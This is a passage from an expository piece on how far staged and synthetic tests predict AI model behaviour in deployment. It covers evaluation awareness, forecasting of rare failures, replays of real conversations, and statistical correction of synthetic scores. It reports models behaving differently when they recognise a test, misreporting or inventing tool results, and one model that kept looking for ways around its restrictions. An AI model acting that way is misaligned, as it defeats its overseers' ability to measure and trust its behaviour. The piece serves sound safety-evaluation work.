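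Models recognize ordinary tests as easily as safety tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of tests, including a mathematics competition, as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called solution.py.

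In these experiments, researchers ask the model directly. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, the answer doesn't show whether the model recognized the test while it was doing the task, so developers also count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. That count is a lower limit on how often the model recognizes a test, since it can do so without writing about it. The rate of such mentions also varies greatly between scenarios. In Williams and colleagues' 15 sets of scheming tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested for alignment in 26.8% of samples overall. But one sabotage test supplied more than half the samples and had a rate of 43.7%, while eight of the sets had a rate of zero.

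Developers report such figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators looked at the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge decided that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 32% to 36%. Forkast, a news site, reports that the testing company Apollo Research found written mentions of an alignment test in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The two 43% figures aren't comparable, because one comes from internal activity and the other from what the model wrote.

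The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in normal use. The exception was a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules.

### Behaving differently because of it

Recognizing a test distorts the result only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in none that it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 43% of the test scenarios, the measured rate will be 1.14%, and if it recognizes 99%, the measured rate will be 0.02%. If recognizing a test doesn't change its behaviour, the measured rate will be the correct 2% in both cases.

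The evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples, and overall it deceived less often when it showed awareness. Apollo Research no longer treats this pattern as clear evidence that GPT-5 behaved better because it recognized the test, since there was no consistent link within individual scenarios. Some scenarios were presumably both easy to recognize as tests and unlikely to provoke deception, which could explain the overall pattern.

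Other studies also suggest that many models behave much the same whether or not they seem to be under observation. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who measured the difference in how often models complied with requests in the two conditions. This compliance gap was above 1% in only five of 25 models. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when models expressed awareness of being evaluated in writing, it had a limited effect on their behaviour.

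Experiments that suppress a model's awareness of being tested provide stronger evidence that this awareness can affect its behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to mention being tested, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. The alteration may have changed more than the model's awareness, so the size of the increase is hard to interpret.

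Altering a model's internal activity can make it act during a test as if it were deployed. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* demonstrates this on a model that researchers had trained to add type hints, which are notes about kinds of data, to its Python code during tests but not in normal use. Because they knew how the model behaved in normal use, they could check that the technique worked. However, a habit that researchers have deliberately trained may be easier to suppress than one that arose by itself.

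Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it would in deployment. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A developer therefore needs to know the direction of the effect to correct a score for it, and cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card estimates neither the direction nor the size.

### No failures in 1,000 scenarios

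Now suppose a model can't recognize the test and passes all 1,000 scenarios. If p is its true failure rate and the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is still 5% when p is about 0.003, so by the usual 95% standard the result is compatible with any failure rate up to about 0.3%. A service with a million uses a day could have about 3,000 failures a day.

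If a model passes all n scenarios, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. To bring that limit down to one failure a day at a million uses a day, the developer would need about three million passed scenarios. Rewording the same 20 situations many times wouldn't provide them, because the reworded versions wouldn't be independent. Similarly, 1,000 invoices made from 20 templates aren't 1,000 independent trials of reading a layout.

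The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of actual use. Safety test scenarios are usually harder than actual use, and even those taken from real requests can be unrepresentative. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", for example, are real requests that earlier models handled badly. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 broke the harassment rules on 21% of the harassment prompts in this set but in only 0.063% of its replies in actual use, so the test overstated the rate by a factor of about 330.

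A hard test can also miss a failure altogether. GPT-5.4 and the three models before it had no failures on the extremism prompts. In deployment, however, GPT-5.4 broke the extremism rules in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies, almost six times GPT-5.2's rate.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A pass or fail result doesn't show how close a model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a finer measure called the elicitation probability, which is the share of a model's answers that would show the unwanted behaviour if someone sent it the same query repeatedly. A query that the model refuses on one attempt may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. By measuring these small probabilities, a developer can detect risk even when no failures occur in a test.

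Most of the danger usually comes from the few riskiest queries, and a larger deployment will include riskier ones than the test did. To forecast how risky, Jones and colleagues give each query a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

where p is its elicitation probability. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar maxima, suggests that for high scores log S(ψ) is often close to a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The riskiest of n queries should sit near the point where S(ψ) = 1/n, which gives

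ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a  and  pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

(The paper prints a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the line before.) Under the formula, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log pₙ by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is two-thirds, and the first two rows come from the test.

| Queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
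| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the most effective query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

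The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The average difference between forecast and true probability was below 0.02, so these large ratios mostly concern tiny probabilities. A developer could use such a forecast to decide where to investigate further, but it is too rough to support a promise about the number of failures.

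In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, they sampled many full answers to each query and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. Sampling like this takes much more compute, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate each query's risk before making a similar forecast.

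The method accounts for a test's small size but not for the fact that the test is staged. It assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and in these experiments a language model wrote them all. If real users ask for things that language model would never write, or attackers adapt to the tested model's refusals, extending the line from the test results will not reliably predict behavior in deployment.

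### Replaying real conversations

In December 2025, Marcus Williams and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a test that needs no invented scenario. They took real conversations with an existing model, removed the last reply, and had a different model write a new one. OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Using conversations people had with GPT-5.2, the company forecast that GPT-5.4 would violate the harassment rules in 46.6 of every 100,000 replies. The rate later observed was 63.4 per 100,000.

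Williams and colleagues' larger follow-up covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They updated their software after GPT-5.4 came out, but finalized the new forecasts before looking at how the model had behaved in deployment. The table lists some of the final figures per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
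| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Of the 20 forecasts, 15 were within a factor of two of the actual rate. One correctly predicted that the rate of invented tool results would triple. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. That forecast was 21 times too low, and it predicted a fall when the rate rose.

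Across three releases, the misbehaviour rates forecast from replays had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others with every model. For GPT-5.4, the correlation works out at 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same. On the researchers' main statistical test, the forecasts did no better than that assumption.

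Replays are more useful when a behaviour's rate changes between releases. Eleven behaviours changed in rate by at least half between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and for eight of them the replay forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. Over three releases, banned content had 13 changes of this size. Replays predicted the direction of 12 of them, while the Challenging Prompts predicted seven. A developer deciding whether a new model has become worse would therefore learn much more from replays than from the Challenging Prompts.

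Replayed conversations also largely avoid the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, close to the 5.4% for real traffic. Li and colleagues found that a conversation keeps traces of the model that wrote its earlier replies, even after another model has rewritten up to nine of the last messages. These traces could affect the new model's behaviour, but they evidently don't make the replay look like a test.

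Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour still didn't match those in deployment. They estimate that without this mismatch, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The same automatic grader labelled the replays and the real replies, so any misbehaviour it overlooks would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate.

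Agents are harder to replay, because a new model may open a file or send a command that the old one didn't. Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the computer's responses, using the original session, a copy of the code and a record of past responses. Another model then tried to tell the real session from the simulated one in each pair. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had them all, about as often as if it had guessed. As with simulated scans, a session that looks real may not cause the same failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) nevertheless relies partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

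Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

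### What old conversations can't contain

The replays cover only conversations the researchers could sample, which excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They also generated only one reply at a time, so they don't show how a user would have reacted. A simulated user could continue the conversation, but would probably be more cooperative than a person.

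Replaying old conversations is also likely to miss rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations and then correcting for that choice, but this works only if the old conversations contain something that would trigger the failure.

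A more capable model may fail in ways that no earlier conversation could trigger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for ways around it. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the problem, and the company paused access to the model. It then wrote new tests based on the incidents and says that improving the model on them made it safer in use, but it gives no figures.

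### Showing that something can happen

One defence of staged tests is that they are meant to show how a model behaves under particular conditions, not to estimate how often that behaviour occurs in deployment. A car crash test is useful because it shows what happens to the passengers when a car hits a wall, even though few drivers hit walls. The 48% result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that the model would exceed its permission under some conditions, which was reason enough to fix it even if those conditions are rare.

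This defence works better for failures than for passes, because a single failure proves that the behaviour is possible in that scenario, while Astra's 0% doesn't prove that it is impossible elsewhere. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a similar caution that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Failing a staged test doesn't necessarily mean a model will misbehave in deployment. If it misbehaved because it detected that the scenario was fake, it might not do so in a real situation. Jones and colleagues also warn that a tester who searches millions of prompts for one that triggers misbehaviour may find a behaviour too rare to occur in practice. The developer should therefore ask whether the test conditions could plausibly arise in deployment and how bad the result would be.

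A staged test can still help estimate how often a failure will occur in deployment if someone measures how often the test's conditions arise in real traffic. The developer can then weight the failure rates by those shares, as the accounting firm did with clean pages and photographs. Suppose that one task in 100,000 is impossible and also gives the model a way to exceed its permission. At a million tasks a day, ten would meet those conditions, and a model that exceeded its permission 48% of the time in the staged test would do so about five times a day. This estimate is right only if the model behaves in the staged scenario as it would in a real one. That assumption can fail badly even when a system doesn't detect that it is being tested, as with the robot arms that knocked over real tableware but never simulated tableware.

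## How can a small real sample check and correct a synthetic set?

A small number of real cases can show how far a staged or generated set misleads, unless the failures are too rare to turn up in them. Suppose the accounting firm has its clerks transcribe 200 pages of its post. It can use those pages to check whether the synthetic set favours the right program and to correct the synthetic scores.

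### Running the check

The firm should first write down the decision it has to make, because a synthetic set can pass a check of how it ranks systems but fail a check of how well it estimates their actual performance.

It should then draw the 200 pages at random from all those that arrived over several months, since clerks who pick the pages themselves may well leave out the crumpled ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) guard against this in robot trials in *Beyond Binary Success*. Their platform draws the object positions at random and selects which ones a laboratory has to repeat on a real robot.

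Next, the firm uses the generator's normal settings to make a synthetic twin of each real page, with the same contents and type of layout. It can then compare failures on each real page with failures on its twin. This tests how the generator renders a page but not which pages it tends to produce, so the firm should also compare the mix of pages in the real sample with the mix in the full synthetic set. When Zhi and colleagues did this for drone images, they found pedestrians in 81% of the real pictures of illegal parking and in none of the synthetic ones.

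The programs in the check should be about equally good, because a very weak one inflates the agreement, as Elm did. Their versions, instructions and settings have to stay the same on both sets. Zhi and colleagues settled all of this before they compared results. They also counted an unreadable answer as one that reported no debris. Dropping those images would have made the systems that often failed to answer properly look better than they were.

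If the firm only needs to rank the programs, the clerks can transcribe fewer pages. Shoshan, Bhonker and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data for Model Selection*, prove that the gap between two classifiers' error rates depends only on the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. When Ash and Birch return the same reading of a page, they are both right or both wrong, so the clerks don't need to transcribe it. If the programs differ on 350 of 1,000 pages, checking those 350 gives the same difference in accuracy as checking all 1,000, but it doesn't give the accuracy of either program.

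Zhi and colleagues compute a 95% interval for the difference between two systems' scores on each set, then classify the pair. A pair is "preserved" if both intervals exclude zero and the same system leads on both sets, "reversed" if both exclude zero but a different system leads on each, and "unresolved" if either interval includes zero. Suppose Birch alone reads 40 of the 200 real pages correctly, and Ash alone reads another 20 correctly. Birch leads by 10 points, with an interval of 2.5 to 17.5. If Ash leads by 2 points on 2,000 synthetic pages, and the programs disagree on 10% of them, the interval for that lead is about 0.6 to 3.4. The pair is reversed, so the firm knows not to trust the synthetic set for this choice. With 50 real pages and the same proportions, the interval for Birch's lead would be −5 to 25, and the pair would be unresolved.

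In the road-debris study, the three pairs that included the leader were preserved and the other three were unresolved.

The firm should set its pass marks before it sees any results, because a synthetic set will usually look good on at least one of the many available measures. It might require that the program with the best synthetic score be within 3 points of field accuracy of the best program on the real pages, that no two programs swap order between the sets, and that the same kind of page cause the most errors on both. To see whether a mark is achievable, it can split the real pages in half and compare the rankings from each half.

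A pass applies only to the programs and the post that the firm tested, so the firm has to test again after a new release or when a large supplier switches from PDFs to phone photographs. A handful of new pages won't be enough, because results from small samples vary too much. Xu and colleagues tested a robot policy that succeeded in 65% of 300 reference trials. In three sets of 20 real trials, it succeeded 75%, 55% and 75% of the time.

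### How little five systems prove

Studies often sum up a check like this in one correlation across systems. Suppose Pearson's r between synthetic and real scores is 0.9. To find its 95% interval, statisticians convert r to a scale on which chance errors are roughly symmetrical and depend only on the number of systems, k:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(k − 3)

For r = 0.9, z is 1.472. With five systems, the standard error is 1/√2, or 0.707, and 1.96 standard errors are 1.386. The interval for z therefore runs from 0.086 to 2.858, which converts back to an r between 0.09 and 0.99.

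| Systems | 95% interval when r = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

An r of 0.9 across five systems could therefore come from a synthetic set that is almost useless or almost perfect. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and that the systems are independent. One outlier like Elm would violate the first assumption. Related systems violate the second, so three releases from one developer, such as the π policies in the robot studies, provide less evidence than three unrelated systems.

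With resampling, the firm does not have to assume that results follow a bell curve. It draws 200 pages from its 200 real pages, putting each back before drawing the next, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the measure it cares about, repeats this 10,000 times, and takes the range covering the middle 95% of the results. The firm has to score every program on the same redrawn pages, as in Zhi and colleagues' study, so that a batch with many hard pages affects them all.

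Redrawing pages shows whether another batch of post would have changed the ranking of these programs, but not whether the agreement would extend to other programs. The firm would have to redraw the programs to check that, which works badly with only five. About one draw in ten contains only one or two different programs, and two points always lie exactly on a straight line. Only testing more programs would solve this. A firm that just wants to choose among the programs it has tested doesn't need the correlation and can compare them pair by pair.

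### Correcting a score with paired trials

A synthetic set that gives the wrong absolute score can still be useful, because real cases show how far off it is. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate and correct this error for robot arms with a method they call SureSim. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a few true measurements to correct many predictions.

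Researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. A real robot tried to pick up the objects, and a simulated robot tried to pick up the models from the same starting positions. Each attempt received a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp. Because a single simulated attempt can fail by chance, the researchers ran 20 for each real starting position, shifting the object slightly each time, and averaged the scores. The simulated robot also tried to pick up hundreds of other objects that the real robot was not tested on.

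Write Yᵢ for the real score on paired case i and fᵢ for the simulated score on the same case, with n such pairs. Write f̃ⱼ for the simulated scores on the N extra cases. The corrected score is

(1/N) Σ f̃ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first part is the average over the extra simulations. The second is the average amount by which the simulator was wrong on the pairs, which Badithela and colleagues call the rectifier. One of their policies had learned to pick up only a tomato, and they tested it on everything else. On the paired objects it averaged 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation, so the simulator was too harsh by 0.058. It averaged 0.174 on the extra simulated objects, which gives a corrected score of 0.174 + 0.058 = 0.232. (Their preferred version also puts the paired simulations into the first average, which makes almost no difference here.)

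The correction works whether the simulator's error is constant or varies, provided that the paired and extra cases come from the same source, because the simulator's average error then cancels out. A bad simulator makes the corrected estimate less precise.

With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the 90% interval for the tomato policy was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Getting an interval that narrow without simulation would have taken more than 80 real trials, so simulation cut the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For π0, which the researchers had trained on seven objects, the reduction was over 20%. Most of the benefit came from the first few hundred simulations, because after that the 60 real trials limited how narrow the interval could get.

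In another test with π0, simulation didn't help. The researchers left out the hardest of the four starting positions, and the robot then averaged 0.983 on the real objects. The simulated average was fairly close, at 0.932, but the simulator's few failures were unrelated to the robot's, and the correlation between paired scores was −0.05. The rectifier's variance was 0.029, about twice the real scores' variance of 0.014, so the simulated scores only added noise.

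### What a real case is worth

The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the real and synthetic results of one system across matched cases. With unlimited synthetic cases, all the remaining uncertainty comes from the rectifier. If the real and synthetic results have standard deviations σ_Y and σ_f, the variance of the corrected score is

(σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f) / n

The real cases alone would give a variance of σ_Y²/n. When the two standard deviations are equal, the corrected variance simplifies to 2(1 − ρ)σ_Y²/n, which is smaller only if ρ is above 0.5. If ρ is below 0.5, the firm would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the synthetic results.

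A weight λ on the synthetic results solves this problem. The estimate becomes the real average plus λ times the difference between the synthetic averages on the extra and the paired cases. Its variance is

(σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n

The variance is smallest at λ = ρσ_Y/σ_f, where it equals (1 − ρ²)σ_Y²/n. The estimate from n real cases is then as precise as one from n/(1 − ρ²) real cases used alone. The table gives this effective sample size for n = 50.

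| ρ | Worth of 50 real cases, best weight | Without a weight, equal variances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 513 | 500 |
| 0.8 | 139 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 42 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) also covers the case where synthetic cases are limited. It replaces ρ² with ρ²N/(n + N), where n is the number of real cases and N is the number of extra synthetic cases. At a ρ of 0.8, 50 real cases are equivalent to about 74 real cases when 50 synthetic cases are added, 102 when 200 are added and 128 when 1,000 are added.

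A high correlation across systems does not imply a high ρ. A simulator can rank ten robots perfectly even if each robot's failures in simulation are unrelated to its failures in reality, which makes ρ zero for every robot. If a program reads 60% of pages correctly on both sets, its real and synthetic results differ on about 10% of matched pages when ρ is 0.8, 29% when it is 0.4, and 48% when it is 0. A large gain therefore requires a synthetic set that closely reproduces which items each system fails on.

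Xu and colleagues' robot trials show why ρ is worth calculating first. Simulated and real outcomes differed in 19 of 60 paired trials with π0.5, which gives a ρ of 0.32. For π0, ρ was 0.48. They used no weight, so the correction should have made their estimates slightly less precise. Yet they report that it cut the spread across three sets of 20 trials from 11.5 points to 2.6 for π0.5, and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π0. Three sets are too few to measure a spread, and luck may explain some of the improvement. The calculation may also have differed from the published formula. With 20 pass-or-fail trials per set and one shared simulated average, estimates from that formula can differ only by multiples of 5 points, but the three estimates for π0.5 are 70%, 66% and 71%.

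Very high values of ρ do occur. *Sim2Val* (2025), a study of self-driving cars, used a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recordings of real drives. It reports a ρ of 0.995 for one measure, the closest distance to other objects at intersections. For that measure, 138 paired scenes with 781 simulations gave as narrow an interval as 807 real scenes. By the formula above, unlimited simulations would have made the 138 scenes worth almost 14,000 real scenes, so the number of simulations limited the precision here, not their quality.

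When the firm compares two programs, Chen and colleagues show that the relevant ρ is the correlation between the real difference and the synthetic difference on each page. Ash and Birch may both fail on blurred pages, real and synthetic, which gives each program a high ρ. Subtracting one result from the other removes those shared failures, and the differences that remain may be much harder to predict. A correction can therefore greatly improve the estimate of each program's performance but do little to show which program is better.

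The same arithmetic works when only the marking is synthetic. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) have an AI model label a large collection of cases and use a small number of human labels to measure and remove its bias. The firm could have a language model mark the programs' readings of 5,000 real pages, and have clerks mark a random 200 of them. This is probably the better use of the clerks' time, because all the pages are real and only the marks need correcting.

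### When the sample is too small to set the weight

In practice nobody knows the best weight, so researchers estimate it from the same few real cases. *PPI++* (2023), which introduced the weighted method, states that the method "always improves over classical inference", but the proof is for very large samples. It doesn't guarantee an improvement for people who use the method because their samples are small.

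*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates when a synthetic set improves an estimate from a small real sample. If the results follow a bell curve, estimating the weight to give the synthetic results loses more precision than it gains unless the correlation ρ is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 real cases and 0.14 for 50. These thresholds are low, but a useless synthetic set will always make the estimate a little worse.

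A bigger problem is that choosing the weight to make the results look precise on 20 cases makes the intervals too narrow. In a test on protein data with a ρ of 0.81, the intervals from 20 cases contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the real data alone. To address this, Mani and colleagues split the real cases in half, set the weight on one half and apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the results. This raises the threshold for ρ to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.35 for 20 cases.

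Badithela and colleagues avoid the problem by using no weight and a type of interval that is valid for any sample size, but this guarantee means that simulation saves fewer real trials. Going by the variances in their trials, simulation could have saved about 48% of the real trials for the tomato policy and 35% for π0, roughly twice what they achieved. They also tested the method from *Sim2Val* and found that its intervals could miss the true value more often as they added simulations.

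Other researchers have tried to choose the weight more safely or make the real cases more informative. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) adjusts how much it relies on synthetic data as evidence about its quality comes in, and falls back on real data when that quality is poor. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) makes the correction by resampling, so the user doesn't need a separate variance formula for each measure. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) chooses which camera angles, table heights and object positions to test next, with a budget of 100 real trials. Cases chosen this way are no longer a random sample, so the tester has to correct for the selection when calculating the average.

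### Learning the correction from other systems

Prediction-powered inference needs real trials of every system it corrects. Shoshan and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement in 2023 by learning a correction from some image classifiers and applying it to others. They had 440 classifiers with known error rates on real photographs, and used 50 to learn the correction and the other 390 to test it.

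The correction gives each synthetic image its own weight. Within each class of image, such as one breed of dog, let eₘ be the real error rate of calibration model m, and let qₖₘ record whether the model classified synthetic image k correctly. The method picks the weights wₖ that minimize

Σₘ (eₘ − Σₖ wₖqₖₘ)² + c Σₖ wₖ²

The first sum makes the weighted synthetic results match the real error rates. Because there are more images than models, many sets of weights would match perfectly by accident. The second sum, with a constant c, penalizes large weights to keep a few images from dominating the result.

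On the best synthetic set, calibration raised Spearman's rho between synthetic and real rankings of the 390 models from 0.893 to 0.986. A second set of real photographs reached about 0.995. Calibrating on only five models gave 0.965. Another set, from an older generator, was useless for ranking before calibration but reached 0.978 afterwards, even though many of its pictures made little sense.

These results may be better than a buyer would get. Shoshan and colleagues divided the 440 models at random, so most of the 390 had close relatives among the 50. A program with a new design might respond differently to the synthetic images, which would make the weights misleading. The models' error rates also ranged from about 15% to 35%, which makes a high rank correlation easier to reach than among a few leading candidates.

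### Errors that remain after correction

Every correction carries over the faults of the real sample. If all 200 pages come from March, but the suppliers who send photographs bill in December, the firm gets a precise estimate for March that doesn't account for the photographs. SureSim has a similar weakness, because its extra simulated objects came from a public repository rather than the collection of real objects. π0 averaged 0.820 on the simulated copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the repository's objects, so its corrected score is about 0.78, although it averaged 0.825 in the real trials. Chance may account for part of that gap, but if the repository's objects are harder, the two scores measure performance on different tasks.

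If the generator never makes a certain kind of page, the correction reduces the resulting error in the average only if that kind turns up in the real sample. A kind that makes up 1% of the post has a 13% chance of being absent from 200 random pages, and a 61% chance of being absent from 50. Even when it is present, the correction only changes the average, so the firm still can't use the synthetic set to find out how programs fail on those pages.

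Rare accidents are harder still. Peng and colleagues' simulator recorded no safety violations in the trials with crowded tableware. Because every simulated result was zero, prediction-powered inference would give the same violation rate as the real trials alone, with no gain in precision.

A correction goes out of date when a developer tunes a system to the synthetic set. After training on generated pages, the program's synthetic score rose from 88 to 95, while its accuracy on real invoices fell from 70% to 67%. Anyone who still subtracted the old correction of 18 points would forecast 77%. New paired cases would reveal the error, but only if the developer hasn't seen them. The firm should keep its transcribed pages private and replace some of them every few months, since a supplier can tune a program to 200 real pages even more easily than to a generator.
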